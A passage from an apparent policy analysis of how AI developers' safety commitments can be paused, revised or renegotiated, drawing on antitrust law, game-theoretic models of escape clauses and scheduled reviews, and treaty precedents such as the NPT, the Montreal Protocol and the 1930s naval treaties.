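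The White House accord of September 2026, signed by the heads of six companies, is the loosest of these arrangements. It describes four layers of control that a company should have: internal safeguards, a team that checks them, an independent external evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories state that they are "committed to doing this" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*), but the accord sets no penalty for a company that fails to do it. Several other companies, including Microsoft, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

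The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that legislators might later write the four layers into law. Those meetings could become scheduled reviews. For now, the accord contains few requirements that could be relaxed, because it does not require a company to stop training or withhold a model under any conditions.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to pause together

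A joint pause would address the problem Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite. If all the leading developers stopped together, none would fall behind the others. Relief terms could then cover a developer whose costs became too high. But such an agreement might be illegal in the United States.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

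The legal risk depends on how a scheme is designed. Felstead discusses one by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the risk is much higher if they sign a formal contract. The risk is in between if each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

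The features that would make a joint pause credible also create antitrust risk. Duties to notify one another, inspections and penalties for cheating are evidence that an agreement exists. This may help explain why companies decided separately to pause in 2026. A company that pauses alone avoids the antitrust risk, but its rivals have no say in how long it pauses.

Relief terms would probably add to the antitrust risk. To claim hardship, a developer might have to show its rivals what its tests cost and when it plans to release its next model, and sharing such information invites suspicion of collusion. If the developer also paid its rivals for permission to release the model, as A pays B in the worked example, the payment could look like part of a cartel arrangement. An independent auditor could keep the figures confidential and decide on relief, but the companies would still be accepting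 shared limits on their products.

A safety justification might not save the agreement even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers argued that price competition endangered public safety, and the Supreme Court still refused to let it ban competitive bidding. A court might treat AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no part in the transactions. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Even if federal officials promised not to sue, state attorneys general still could.

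The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects some cooperation from antitrust liability. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research projects, and it limits plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses if the companies have notified the government. This could help developers who want to design safety tests together. It probably would not cover a pause, because the act excludes most agreements that restrict what the members sell or what other research they do. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint testing and information sharing.

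New guidance could reduce that fear. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that the agencies explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. The cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because developers would not be conspiring by obeying the law. Lawmakers or an agency would then write the relief terms, so rivals would not have to negotiate them with one another.

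*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps for slowing AI development. A company can take the first step alone, as Anthropic did when it let in outside evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei concedes that some forms of the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support.

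In his second essay, Amodei calls for legislation that, besides the waiting period, would let regulators block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain level of capability without adequate safety and security. A developer in difficulty would then have to persuade a regulator instead of rewriting its own policy, as it can today. OpenAI has also proposed common standards, so that companies that take more precautions are not at a disadvantage, but InfoCom notes that OpenAI has not specified who would enforce them.

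### Whether companies should revise their own policies freely

Holden Karnofsky defends frequent revision in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He works at Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0 and is married to the company's president, so he is not a neutral observer. He thinks people should judge each change on its merits rather than presume that change is bad. In his view, it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not every change should be hard.

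His strongest point is that companies may promise less if people treat every later change as a broken promise. He writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected that reaction. He also worries that companies afraid of admitting mistakes will keep rules that do not work. Anthropic's testing interval may be an example, since holding the company to three months would have preserved the promise but might have made the tests worse.

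Others had understood the policy as a firmer promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalls Anthropic employees describing it as an explicit commitment and urging him to hold the company to it. If people relied on that description when they decided to work for Anthropic or to trust it, they lost something when the company revised the policy, and they had no say in the revision.

The more general objection is that a company faces no set penalty for revising its own policy. As with an escape clause that carries no penalty, outsiders cannot tell a company that needs relief from one that merely wants it. Karnofsky's test requires someone to distinguish good reasons from bad ones. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Outsiders can criticise the changes but cannot block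 them.

Weakening a commitment does some harm to a developer's reputation. Anthropic lists its changes publicly, and critics have noticed them. California law adds a small further deterrent. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the state can penalise it for failing to follow its published framework. But the law holds the developer to the current version, so a company that finds a promise too burdensome can avoid the penalty by changing the promise first.

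A required notice period would make it slightly harder for a company to loosen its policy. Anthropic can currently publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If it had to wait six months, the change it made in May 2025, eight days before it introduced the security standard, would have taken effect too late to make that introduction easier. But Anthropic would also write the notice rule, and could remove it in the same way unless a law or contract prevented it.

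## When scheduled review and renegotiation help, and when they do harm

At a scheduled review, a party that wants a lighter obligation has to persuade the others, who can ask for evidence and attach conditions, whereas a company can loosen its own safety policy without anyone's consent. When the costs of compliance last, a review may also work better than an escape clause, because it can replace a payment in every bad period with a lighter obligation that the party can meet.

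### What a review does for developer A

In the example with persistent costs, a bad period was followed by another with probability *p* = 0.8. A left the agreement in its first bad period because using the escape clause cost 10, while A's future gains from the agreement were worth only 6.1.

Now suppose that A pays 10 once, and a review then reduces its duty to lighter tests for as long as its costs stay high. The lighter tests cost A 6 instead of 14 and are worth 7 to B instead of 10. When A's costs fall, it returns to full tests.

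Let V be what A expects to gain from an ordinary period onwards, and W what it expects from a bad period with relief onwards. B's compliance is worth 10 to A, so A gains 4 in each period of relief:

W = 4 + 0.7 × (0.8W + 0.2V).

In an ordinary period A gains 6, and one ordinary period in 45 leads to a bad one. Solving for both values gives V = 19.6 and W = 15.3. A's future gains in its first bad period are therefore

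0.7 × (0.8 × 15.3 + 0.2 × 19.6) = 11.3.

This is more than 10, so A pays and stays.

Cutting the price of escape to 8 would also have kept A in the agreement. B would receive 40 in payments over an average bad spell of five periods. With the review, B receives a payment of 10 and then four rounds of tests worth 7 each, for a total of 38, which is about the same. The public does better with the review because A keeps testing in periods when it would otherwise have paid to skip the tests.

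The result depends on how soon the review comes. If A faced a cost of 10 in each of two bad periods before any relief began, its future gains would be worth only 9.0 in the first, less than the cost of complying, so it would leave before the review. A review on a fixed date can easily come too late for a party whose costs have just risen, so drafters would need either short intervals between reviews or a way for a party to call one early.

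### Reviewing an agreement to learn how it works

The best-known argument for planned renegotiation is that it lets states act on what they learn under an agreement. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models two states that know how much they will gain in total from an agreement but not how that gain will be divided between them. She compares the agreement to a product whose quality buyers discover only by using it.

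In each period, the agreement and outside events together produce these outcomes:

- State 1 gets *m* + *e* + *u*₁.
- State 2 gets *g* − (*m* + *e*) + *u*₂.

Here *g* is the total gain, *m* is the share state 1 expects, and *e* is the error in that expectation. Chance sets this error when the agreement starts, and it never changes. The terms *u*₁ and *u*₂ are noise, such as a good harvest, and change every period. Each state sees only its total, so it needs time to separate the agreement's lasting effect from the noise.

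The states can sign one long agreement, or a short one that they renegotiate when it ends. Renegotiation is costly, but it lets them correct the shares using what they have learned. Koremenos assumes that states dislike risk and finds that they choose renegotiation more readily when they are less certain about *e*. They choose it less readily when there is more noise, because they learn less from each period. If they do plan to renegotiate, more noise makes it better to wait longer.

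In her simulations, the agreement yields a gain of 8, which the states expect to split equally, and *e* is −2, 0 or 2. The states prefer the long agreement when −2 and 2 each have a probability of 0.3, but switch to the renegotiated one as that probability rises towards 0.5. This is partly because a state with a bad enough result breaks the long agreement, which harms both states.

The distinction between *e* and *u* is close to the one between lasting and temporary costs. Suppose one developer in ten has permanently high testing costs, and the others have a bad period one time in ten. B should put the chance that A's costs are permanently high at 53 percent after A's first bad period, and at 92 percent after two in a row. If the other developers had bad periods three times in ten, B would need to see four in a row to be as confident.

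Waiting for that evidence conflicts with A's need for early relief, since A leaves the agreement if it has to bear the cost twice. The parties could grant provisional relief after the first bad period and decide later whether to extend it.

Koremenos also suggests that different kinds of uncertainty call for different provisions. Political shocks such as wars and banking panics lead states to include a right to suspend their obligations. If repeated shocks keep changing who gains from an agreement, states may sign a series of short agreements instead. With many parties, renegotiating each time may be too burdensome, so states may let an institution adjust the terms. This fits the argument that escape clauses suit temporary compliance costs and work less well for lasting ones.

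Koremenos's model leaves out lying, though. Both states start with the same beliefs, and whatever one gains from *e* the other loses, so as each learns its own position it also learns its rival's. Rivals can learn much less from a developer's testing costs. Koremenos also holds bargaining power constant, so renegotiation restores the split the states first intended. A developer with lasting high costs might have less bargaining power, because its rivals expect it to fall behind, or more, because they fear it will leave the agreement.

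There is some evidence that states renegotiate agreements after learning what their commitments entail, legally and politically. Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue this about investment treaties in *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?* Arbitration cases brought by foreign investors are an important source of this knowledge. Such a case reveals a cost the government did not expect, and other governments can often see the case, unlike a developer's testing bill.

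### How common these provisions are

Rosendorff and Milner think that states use sunset clauses and planned renegotiation less than escape clauses because sunset clauses and renegotiation cost more. Koremenos later collected data relevant to this view. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations and concluded between 1925 and 2004. More than half have a fixed end date, and many of those led to another fixed-term agreement or a series of them.

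In the sample used in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016), more than 80 percent of economic agreements have fixed terms, compared with just over half of environmental agreements. The average agreement has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. *Networked Nonproliferation*, citing Koremenos, reports that about half of security treaties have limited terms, averaging five years.

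So the claim that states use these provisions less does not hold for treaties in general, though it may hold for trade agreements, almost all of which have some kind of escape clause. The data also do not show that renegotiation is easy, since states might accept a heavy burden where they expect large changes. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) finds that states use fixed terms more when uncertainty is greater and less when such terms are more burdensome, so Rosendorff and Milner are right that the burden matters. A fixed term is also not quite the same as a review, because some agreements with an end date simply lapse.

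The coffee agreements are the clearest example of renegotiation dealing with a lasting change. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and steady coffee prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while fast-growing African producers wanted room to expand. The countries probably could not have agreed on a permanent division, so the agreement had a limited term. Later negotiations changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Koremenos reports that Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent between the first and last of these agreements.

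An escape clause would not have helped the African producers, because their growth was lasting and a year's exemption from the quota would have left them with the same problem the next year. Coffee exports are easy to count, so no country had to take another's word for how much it could sell, and the importing countries helped to police the quotas. But AI developers who renegotiated testing duties would be arguing about costs that mostly only one side could see.

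Koremenos regards the end of the quotas as a success, because prices had stabilised, Latin American economies had diversified and the United States no longer needed the arrangement for Cold War reasons. It can also be seen less favourably, because the quota system ended in 1989 when members, after four successful bargains, could not agree on how to divide the market.

### When a false claim pays

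Relief that follows a review is worth more than one period of escape, so it is more tempting to lie to get it. Suppose A falsely claims hardship in an ordinary period, when full tests cost it 4. It pays 10 instead of 4, an extra 6. The lighter tests then cost it 2 instead of 4, so it saves 2 in every later period for as long as the others believe it.

At a discount factor of 0.7, savings that last indefinitely are worth 2 × 2.33, or 4.7. That is less than 6, so A tells the truth. At 0.9, the same savings are worth 2 × 9, or 18, and lying is very profitable. (A might later fall into real hardship, but this is unlikely enough in any one period that it barely changes the figures.)

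| How long relief lasts | Savings at a discount factor of 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three periods | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Five periods | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Indefinitely | 4.7 | 8.0 | 18.0 |

A developer loses 6 by lying, so it gains overall only where the table shows more than 6. If relief is indefinite, it gains whenever its discount factor is above 0.75. Patience has made the agreement stronger so far, but here it makes lying more attractive, because a patient developer places more value on future years of cheaper tests.

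Raising the payment would not solve this unless the parties knew how patient A was. If A's discount factor were 0.9, the payment would have to be 22 to deter it from lying. An honest A with the same discount factor would make that payment and stay in the agreement, but an honest A with a discount factor of 0.7 would leave.

Limiting relief to three periods deters false claims and keeps an honest developer in the agreement. At a discount factor of 0.9, the savings from lying fall to 4.9, so the lie loses money, but a fourth period would make it profitable again. The limit does little harm to an honest developer that can pay 10 and claim again if its costs are still high. At a discount factor of 0.7, an honest A's future gains fall from 11.3 to 10.9, still enough to keep it in the agreement. Barring renewed claims would undermine the relief, because about 41 percent of bad spells would outlast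 it, and A would then face full tests at a cost of 14.

The alternative is to verify A's costs. If an auditor checked only once, before relief began, it would have to expose two thirds of false claims to remove the gain from lying at 0.9. If it checked before every period of relief, and ended the relief when it found a lie, a one-in-six chance of exposure each time would be enough. Repeated checks would work with a much less accurate auditor, which is an argument for reviewing relief regularly once the parties have granted it.

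Without either safeguard, a review could be worse for the agreement than a plain escape clause, because every patient developer would claim hardship, pay once and run the lighter tests permanently. These figures also exclude any other penalty for lying. If lying also led to a fine or the loss of future relief, weaker checks would be enough, provided that A would rather accept the penalty than leave the agreement.

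### Neglecting to cut costs

Verifying a developer's costs does not stop it from letting them stay high. A developer that expects to be excused from expensive tests at a review has less reason to look for cheaper ones, so its hardship may be real but avoidable.

The example shows roughly how large this effect is at a discount factor of 0.7. Suppose A could spend money at the start of a bad period to turn it into an ordinary one. It would spend up to 6.6 if it were paying 7 to escape in every bad period, but only up to 4.3 with the lighter duty.

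Time-limited relief restores much of the incentive. When three periods of relief run out, A has to pay 10 to claim again, and it would spend up to 8.7 to avoid being in a bad period at that point. The parties could also make relief conditional on a plan for cheaper testing, as some trade rules require a protected industry to adjust. This helps only with costs that the developer can control, and it can do little about a rival that has caught up or a growing market that it has agreed to stay out of.

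Whether a review helps also depends on what would happen without it. At a price of 10, A would have left the agreement in its first bad period, and then it would have had no tests to make cheaper. Weakening A's incentive to make tests cheaper is acceptable if A would otherwise run no tests, but not if A would have stayed anyway.

### Bargaining punishments away

Stopping cooperation after a breach usually hurts both sides. So once A has broken its promise, B may prefer to meet A, forgive it and start again, and a scheduled review provides an obvious occasion. If A expects this, B's threat to stop cooperating no longer deters A from breaking its promise.

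Suppose A stops testing in its first bad period without paying the 10, and expects the next review to restore the agreement, with the lighter duty, after one period without cooperation. Cooperation would have gained A an average of 4.4 in that period, which is worth about 3 today. A saves 10 and loses 3, so it breaks the promise.

Koremenos assumes this problem away by allowing only punishments that the parties would not want to renegotiate. One example is a rule that a party in breach can return only after compensating the others. B then has less reason to forgive A, because B receives the money. The compensation has to be higher than the original price of escape, or A would do better by paying late, but not so high that A prefers to stay out.

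Another reply is to limit what the parties can reopen. Ramey and Watson (1999), in *Conditioning Institutions and Renegotiation*, argue that institutions can sustain cooperation by limiting repeated bargaining, partly because parties cannot freely change the labels an institution has attached to past events. In an AI agreement, an auditor might publish a finding that a developer skipped its tests. The other parties could still forgive the developer, but they could not easily agree to call the breach a misunderstanding. A charter might also let reviews change future testing duties but not cancel penalties for past breaches.

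The same limit would help deter false claims. After a claim, the parties are tempted to drop terms whose only purpose was to discourage lying, as the work on fiscal rules showed. If each review routinely extends relief without a new payment, a three-period limit on relief will not deter false claims.

### Leaving on the review date

A known date lets parties prepare to leave. Finke considers an agreement with a compute cap that expires after a fixed time unless the signatories vote to extend it. A fixed term is easy to verify and has many precedents, but developers who expect the cap to lapse could spend the last months preparing for a rapid expansion. Signatories might then have to restrict those preparations too, which would make enforcement harder. Companies and other interested groups would also be able to concentrate their lobbying on a single vote.

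This objection is much stronger against a sunset clause than against a review. Under a review, a developer that wants the obligation to end cannot end it by blocking a decision and would have to withdraw openly. In Koremenos's model, by contrast, the first agreement has ended by the time the states renegotiate, so each state bargains knowing that failure would leave them with no agreement.

A review cannot rescue an agreement that has already stopped being worthwhile. In Gan's model of a pause, the two states would no longer sustain the agreement after month 18.9, so a first review at month 24 would come too late.

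### Consensus and deadlock

If every party must agree to a change, any one of them can block relief for a developer with high compliance costs. A party may do so because it doubts the developer's claim, hopes the developer will fall behind, or wants something unrelated in return. The developer then has to choose between full compliance and withdrawal, as it would without a review.

One advantage of deadlock is that it prevents the parties from weakening the existing obligation. Majority voting would make relief easier to grant, but rivals in the same position could vote to relax the rules for one another. The parties could instead let an independent body decide on temporary relief for one party and require broad agreement for permanent changes to everyone's duties. A party whose secrets or market position depended on the decision would probably want some right of appeal.

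### Nuclear reviews that fail and a treaty that survives

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has the longest record of scheduled reviews in arms control. Its parties meet every five years to examine how the treaty is working. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

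In the 1960s, many states worried that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would impose lasting costs. Koremenos recounts that Japan's nuclear industry feared inspections could be expensive and might require plants to shut down. Others feared falling behind in civilian technology or losing the protection of nuclear allies. As late as 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, but West Germany and Italy refused to bind themselves indefinitely to something so uncertain. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which the parties would decide how long to extend the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

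Koremenos presents the 1995 extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the pattern her model predicts, with a trial period followed by a permanent agreement. The states did know more in 1995 than in 1970. But the United States also had its ambassadors lobby for the extension in every member state, so the outcome reflects pressure as well as learning. This fits Finke's point that an end date attracts lobbying, though in this case the lobbying kept the treaty in force.

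The regular reviews have been less successful. At the ten conferences between 1975 and 2022, the parties agreed on a full final document only four times, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. In 1990, several states led by Mexico made a ban on nuclear tests a condition for extending the treaty, and the conference ended without consensus. A final document is an imperfect measure of success, because parties can agree on one by leaving out everything they disagree about, but the consensus rule clearly produces deadlock.

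The treaty let a majority decide on extension at the 1995 conference, while the ordinary review needed consensus. The parties adopted the extension without a vote but could not agree on a review of the previous five years. The American campaign concentrated on the extension, so the voting rule does not fully explain the difference. But opponents of the extension who knew they were outnumbered had little to gain from holding out.

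The treaty survived failed reviews because its obligations continued. Before the 1980 conference, analysts worried that a bad result would drive states to withdraw. The conference failed, but no state left. The only state to announce a withdrawal, North Korea, did so in 2003, between conferences. This is some evidence against the fear that review dates prompt states to leave, although members of an AI treaty would face a different kind of pressure if they were competing for more compute each year.

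The NPT provides less evidence on whether reviews relieve a party whose compliance costs stay high, because its reviews have never excused a state from its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Many members did not want such weapons, so they gave up little by keeping the promise. Others may have stayed because of alliances, sanctions or fear of how their neighbours would respond. The main changes to inspections and export controls followed shocks such as India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Governments worked out these changes mostly in other bodies, without waiting for the next five-year review.

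### Biological weapons reviews without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar review cycle but no inspectors. It entered into force in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Review conferences have added modest duties. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information each year about certain laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, and in 1991 they widened the exchange. States are not legally required to submit these reports, and many do not.

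A review can achieve little when the parties cannot verify what they are told. The Soviet Union took part in the Biological Weapons Convention's review conferences of 1980 and 1986 while secretly running a large biological weapons programme. This was a hidden breach rather than a false claim of hardship, but a party willing to conceal a weapons programme at a review could also invent a cost of compliance.

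Attempts to add inspections ran into a lasting cost of their own. Negotiators spent several years on a protocol that would have let inspectors visit laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would put commercial and defence secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. The review conference later that year broke up without agreement and resumed a year later. The parties did not set up a new working group with verification on its agenda until 2022.

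A secret cannot be recovered once an inspection exposes it, so a six-month exemption from inspections would only have postponed the American objection. A review could in principle have found a less intrusive form of inspection, but the consensus rule let one state's objection prevent any inspections for everyone. The United States may also have had other doubts about the protocol, so the case does not show how much the risk to secrets mattered on its own. It does suggest that AI developers should agree before signing on how auditors will protect secrets, since a later review may never add verification.

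### The Paris Agreement's five-year pledges

The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in 2015, gives each country more control over its own burden. Countries submit new national pledges to limit emissions every five years, and they also assess their collective progress every five years, starting in 2023. A country with high costs can choose a modest target from the start, which may be one reason almost every state joined.

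The Paris Agreement's reviews are supposed to lead only to stronger pledges. Article 4 says that each new pledge will go further than the last, and that a country may adjust its existing pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". It provides no procedure for a country that needs relief. The committee that oversees compliance cannot punish a country for a weak or missed target.

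Countries have found informal ways to get relief. In 2020 Brazil kept its percentage target for 2030 but used a higher estimate of its emissions in the base year, so the same percentage allowed it to emit more. In 2023, after criticism and a change of government, it returned to its original level. The five-year cycle alone did not prevent the change, but a formal review of the base-year figures might have caught it sooner. An AI developer could get similar relief by redefining which models need a full test.

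Late pledges are another warning. New pledges, covering the years to 2035, were due in February 2025, but fewer than 20 of roughly 195 parties met the deadline. By the end of September, 64 had submitted one, and many more followed around the climate conference in November. Some governments were probably waiting for rivals to go first, while others had elections or lacked staff and data, so lateness alone doesn't show that compliance is costly. The delay also didn't suspend any existing targets, because most earlier pledges run to 2030.

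The agreement shows that a five-year cycle can keep nearly all members participating while allowing a good deal of delay and quiet weakening of commitments. It doesn't show whether reviews would help a party keep a demanding common duty, because its members set their own duties. Five years would be far too long for an AI developer whose costs jump within months. A developer that benefits from an old, lenient duty would also have good reason to submit its new plan late. Drafters could remove that advantage by making a stricter default duty apply automatically from the day after the deadline.

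## Adjustment rules agreed in advance

If a review needs consensus, a single state can keep an old limit in place by refusing a new one. An adjustment rule removes this veto because the parties agree at signing on who may change a limit, on what evidence and by what vote, or on a formula that changes it without a vote. A party that dislikes the result must accept it or leave the agreement.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

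The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties adjust these limits in four steps:

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the available substitutes and their costs, at least every four years.
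2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
4. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice.

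The original voting rule favoured the heaviest users, because the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of total consumption. The 1990 amendment, which UNEP (the United Nations Environment Programme) publishes, replaced this condition with the two separate majorities. An AI treaty would face the same choice. Weighting votes by computing power would let one or two states block every change, but if votes were equal, states with few chips could set limits for those with many.

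The parties need an amendment rather than an adjustment to add a new chemical, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The 2016 Kigali Amendment added HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), Azerbaijan ratified it in November 2025 and Madagascar in August 2026, almost ten years after the parties adopted it. An adjustment can bind every party within a year or so of the first proposal.

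Between 1990 and 2018, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted seven rounds of adjustments and five amendments. The original protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. A 1990 adjustment required a complete phase-out by 2000, and a 1992 adjustment moved that deadline to 1996. A 2007 adjustment sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs. EPA's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* describes how the parties repeatedly strengthened the agreement by adding chemicals and bringing dates forward. But some changes loosened the rules, such as the 2018 round, which let developed countries keep using small amounts of HCFCs for purposes such as rocket engines and burn treatments.

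The parties can also adjust the weights used to compare chemicals. Each country multiplies its tonnes of a chemical by that chemical's weight, which represents the damage a tonne does to the ozone layer. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records changes from 1995, when the parties also lowered the weight for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. They could update the weights as the science improved, without reopening the treaty.

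The parties appear to have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The option of a majority vote may still have mattered, since a state that wanted to hold out knew that the others could outvote it. It could withdraw, but the protocol bans trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it. A similar voting rule in an AI treaty would be much weaker if a state could leave and still buy all the chips it wanted.

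Tightening was also easier because substitutes for CFCs became available and many turned out to be affordable. Developing countries had an extra ten years to phase out most chemicals, and a fund paid for much of their conversion. The other parties thus pay a country with high costs so that it complies, whereas a price of escape would charge it for not complying. The fund pays for specific projects, such as refitting a factory, whose costs outsiders can check. The parties to an AI treaty could pay for a poorer signatory's testing laboratory in the same way.

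The protocol also offers relief by letting a country transfer part of its production allowance to another, as long as the two countries' production stays within their combined limit. This works for the ozone layer because the damage depends on the world total. Similar transfers would undermine a cap on the size of a single training run, because a developer that bought a rival's allowance could train a more dangerous model than either could under the cap.

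### Twenty years of exemptions for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers use to kill pests in the soil before planting. Developed countries had to cut their use in steps, to 30 percent of the 1991 level by 2003 and to zero in 2005. For some crops, however, no affordable alternative worked well enough. The parties dealt with this lasting cost by granting critical-use exemptions for named uses in fixed quantities, generally for a year at a time.

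A country that wants an exemption must show that it has no feasible alternative and that existing stocks cannot meet its needs. A technical committee examines the request and recommends an amount, and the parties decide. The country must also report what it used and present a plan for phasing out the use, but it does not pay the other parties. It should not ask for more than before unless something unforeseen has happened.

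*Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), by the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, lists the amounts that the parties approved through 2024. Developing countries could apply from 2015, when their phase-out was due.

| Year | Developed countries (tonnes) | Developing countries (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | – |
| 2008 | 6,990 | – |
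| 2011 | 2,343 | – |
| 2014 | 484 | – |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 |
| 2018 | 35 | 210 |
| 2021 | 34 | 36 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 |

The amount for 2025 comes from UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*, which covers a single use, strawberry plants in Canada. Canada has promised not to ask for an exemption for 2026. Countries submitted more than 140 requests for 2005 and only one for 2025.

The exemptions were generous at first. The United States was allowed to use 9,553 tonnes in 2005, about 37 percent of its 1991 level, which the archived page *Other Regulatory Information* gives as 25,528 tonnes. It produced or imported 7,613 tonnes for these uses that year. This was 30 percent of the 1991 level, the same as the limit for the two previous years, so the first year of the ban required almost no further cut from American farmers. American companies also held 12,994 tonnes in stock at the end of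 2004, more than the exemption. TEAP points out that such stocks are private property and may not be available to the farmers who need them, but the figures suggest that the early reviews were lenient.

The committee and the parties did cut some requests. Developed countries asked for 18,704 tonnes for 2005 and received 14 percent less. Most of the later decline came from countries asking for less each year as farmers adopted alternatives or used up old stocks. The last few uses were hard to eliminate. Canada's exemption stayed at 5.261 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2020. Its growers are on Prince Edward Island, where the local government rejects the main chemical substitutes over groundwater concerns, and growing the plants without soil was expensive to scale up.

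An escape clause that barred repeated use would have worked badly for these growers, who needed relief for two decades. A permanent exemption would have given them little reason to look for alternatives. Annual permission for a named use and a limited quantity kept some pressure on them without forcing them to stop before they had a substitute. The growers' claims were also fairly easy to test, because independent scientists can find out whether another treatment kills the same pests. A developer's claim that it has no cheaper way to test a model would be harder to check, at least while the methods are secret.

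The wind-down looks less complete if exempt uses are counted. The protocol exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine, such as fumigating goods before shipping. The Ozone Secretariat reports about 8,000 tonnes of such use in 2024, roughly 2,000 times the critical uses approved that year. TEAP thinks unreported stocks may amount to another 1,000 tonnes. Whether a country has complied can also depend on how its use is classified. Sri Lanka appeared to have exceeded its 2024 limit until it confirmed that the gas had gone to quarantine and similar uses.

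### Naval limits that rose when outsiders built more

The naval treaties of the 1930s included rules for loosening their limits. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy did not accept these caps, so the treaty included an escalator clause, Article 21. A party could exceed its caps if it judged that new ships built by a country not bound by them materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make proportionate increases in the same class of ship.

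Britain invoked the clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. This was a large increase over the 150,000-ton destroyer limit, but its practical effect was smaller because the ships already existed and the treaty was due to expire at the end of the year. The clause let Britain keep the ships without a quarrel over whether it had broken the treaty, though the short time left makes this a weak test of such clauses.

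A second London treaty, signed in March 1936 by the United States, Britain and France, limited the size of individual ships. Japan had given notice to end the earlier Washington Naval Treaty and then walked out of the negotiations for the new one. The new treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the lower one by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the limit rose automatically.

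The 35,000-ton limit had an escalator clause. If an outsider built or acquired a ship above the limit, the signatories could depart from it as far as their security required, after notifying one another and trying to keep the increase small. In February 1938 they asked Japan whether it was building larger battleships, and Japan refused to say. They invoked the clause in March and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons. They were acting on suspicion and underestimated what Japan was building, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons begun in November 1937.

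The clause arguably preserved the agreement. The three signatories stayed in the treaty, told one another their plans and agreed on a common limit, although each could have withdrawn and built whatever it liked. Britain also said it would not go above 40,000 tons for the time being. The treaty remained in force until the war began in 1939.

But the treaty was meant to restrain competition among the main naval powers, and it could not do that without Japan. By 1938 the signatories were setting the limit by what they thought Japan was building, and the United States went on to build battleships of 45,000 tons. The clause kept Britain, France and the United States cooperating after the treaty's larger purpose had mostly failed, so they avoided a pointless race among themselves. That was useful, but it was a much smaller achievement than the limit's survival on paper suggests.

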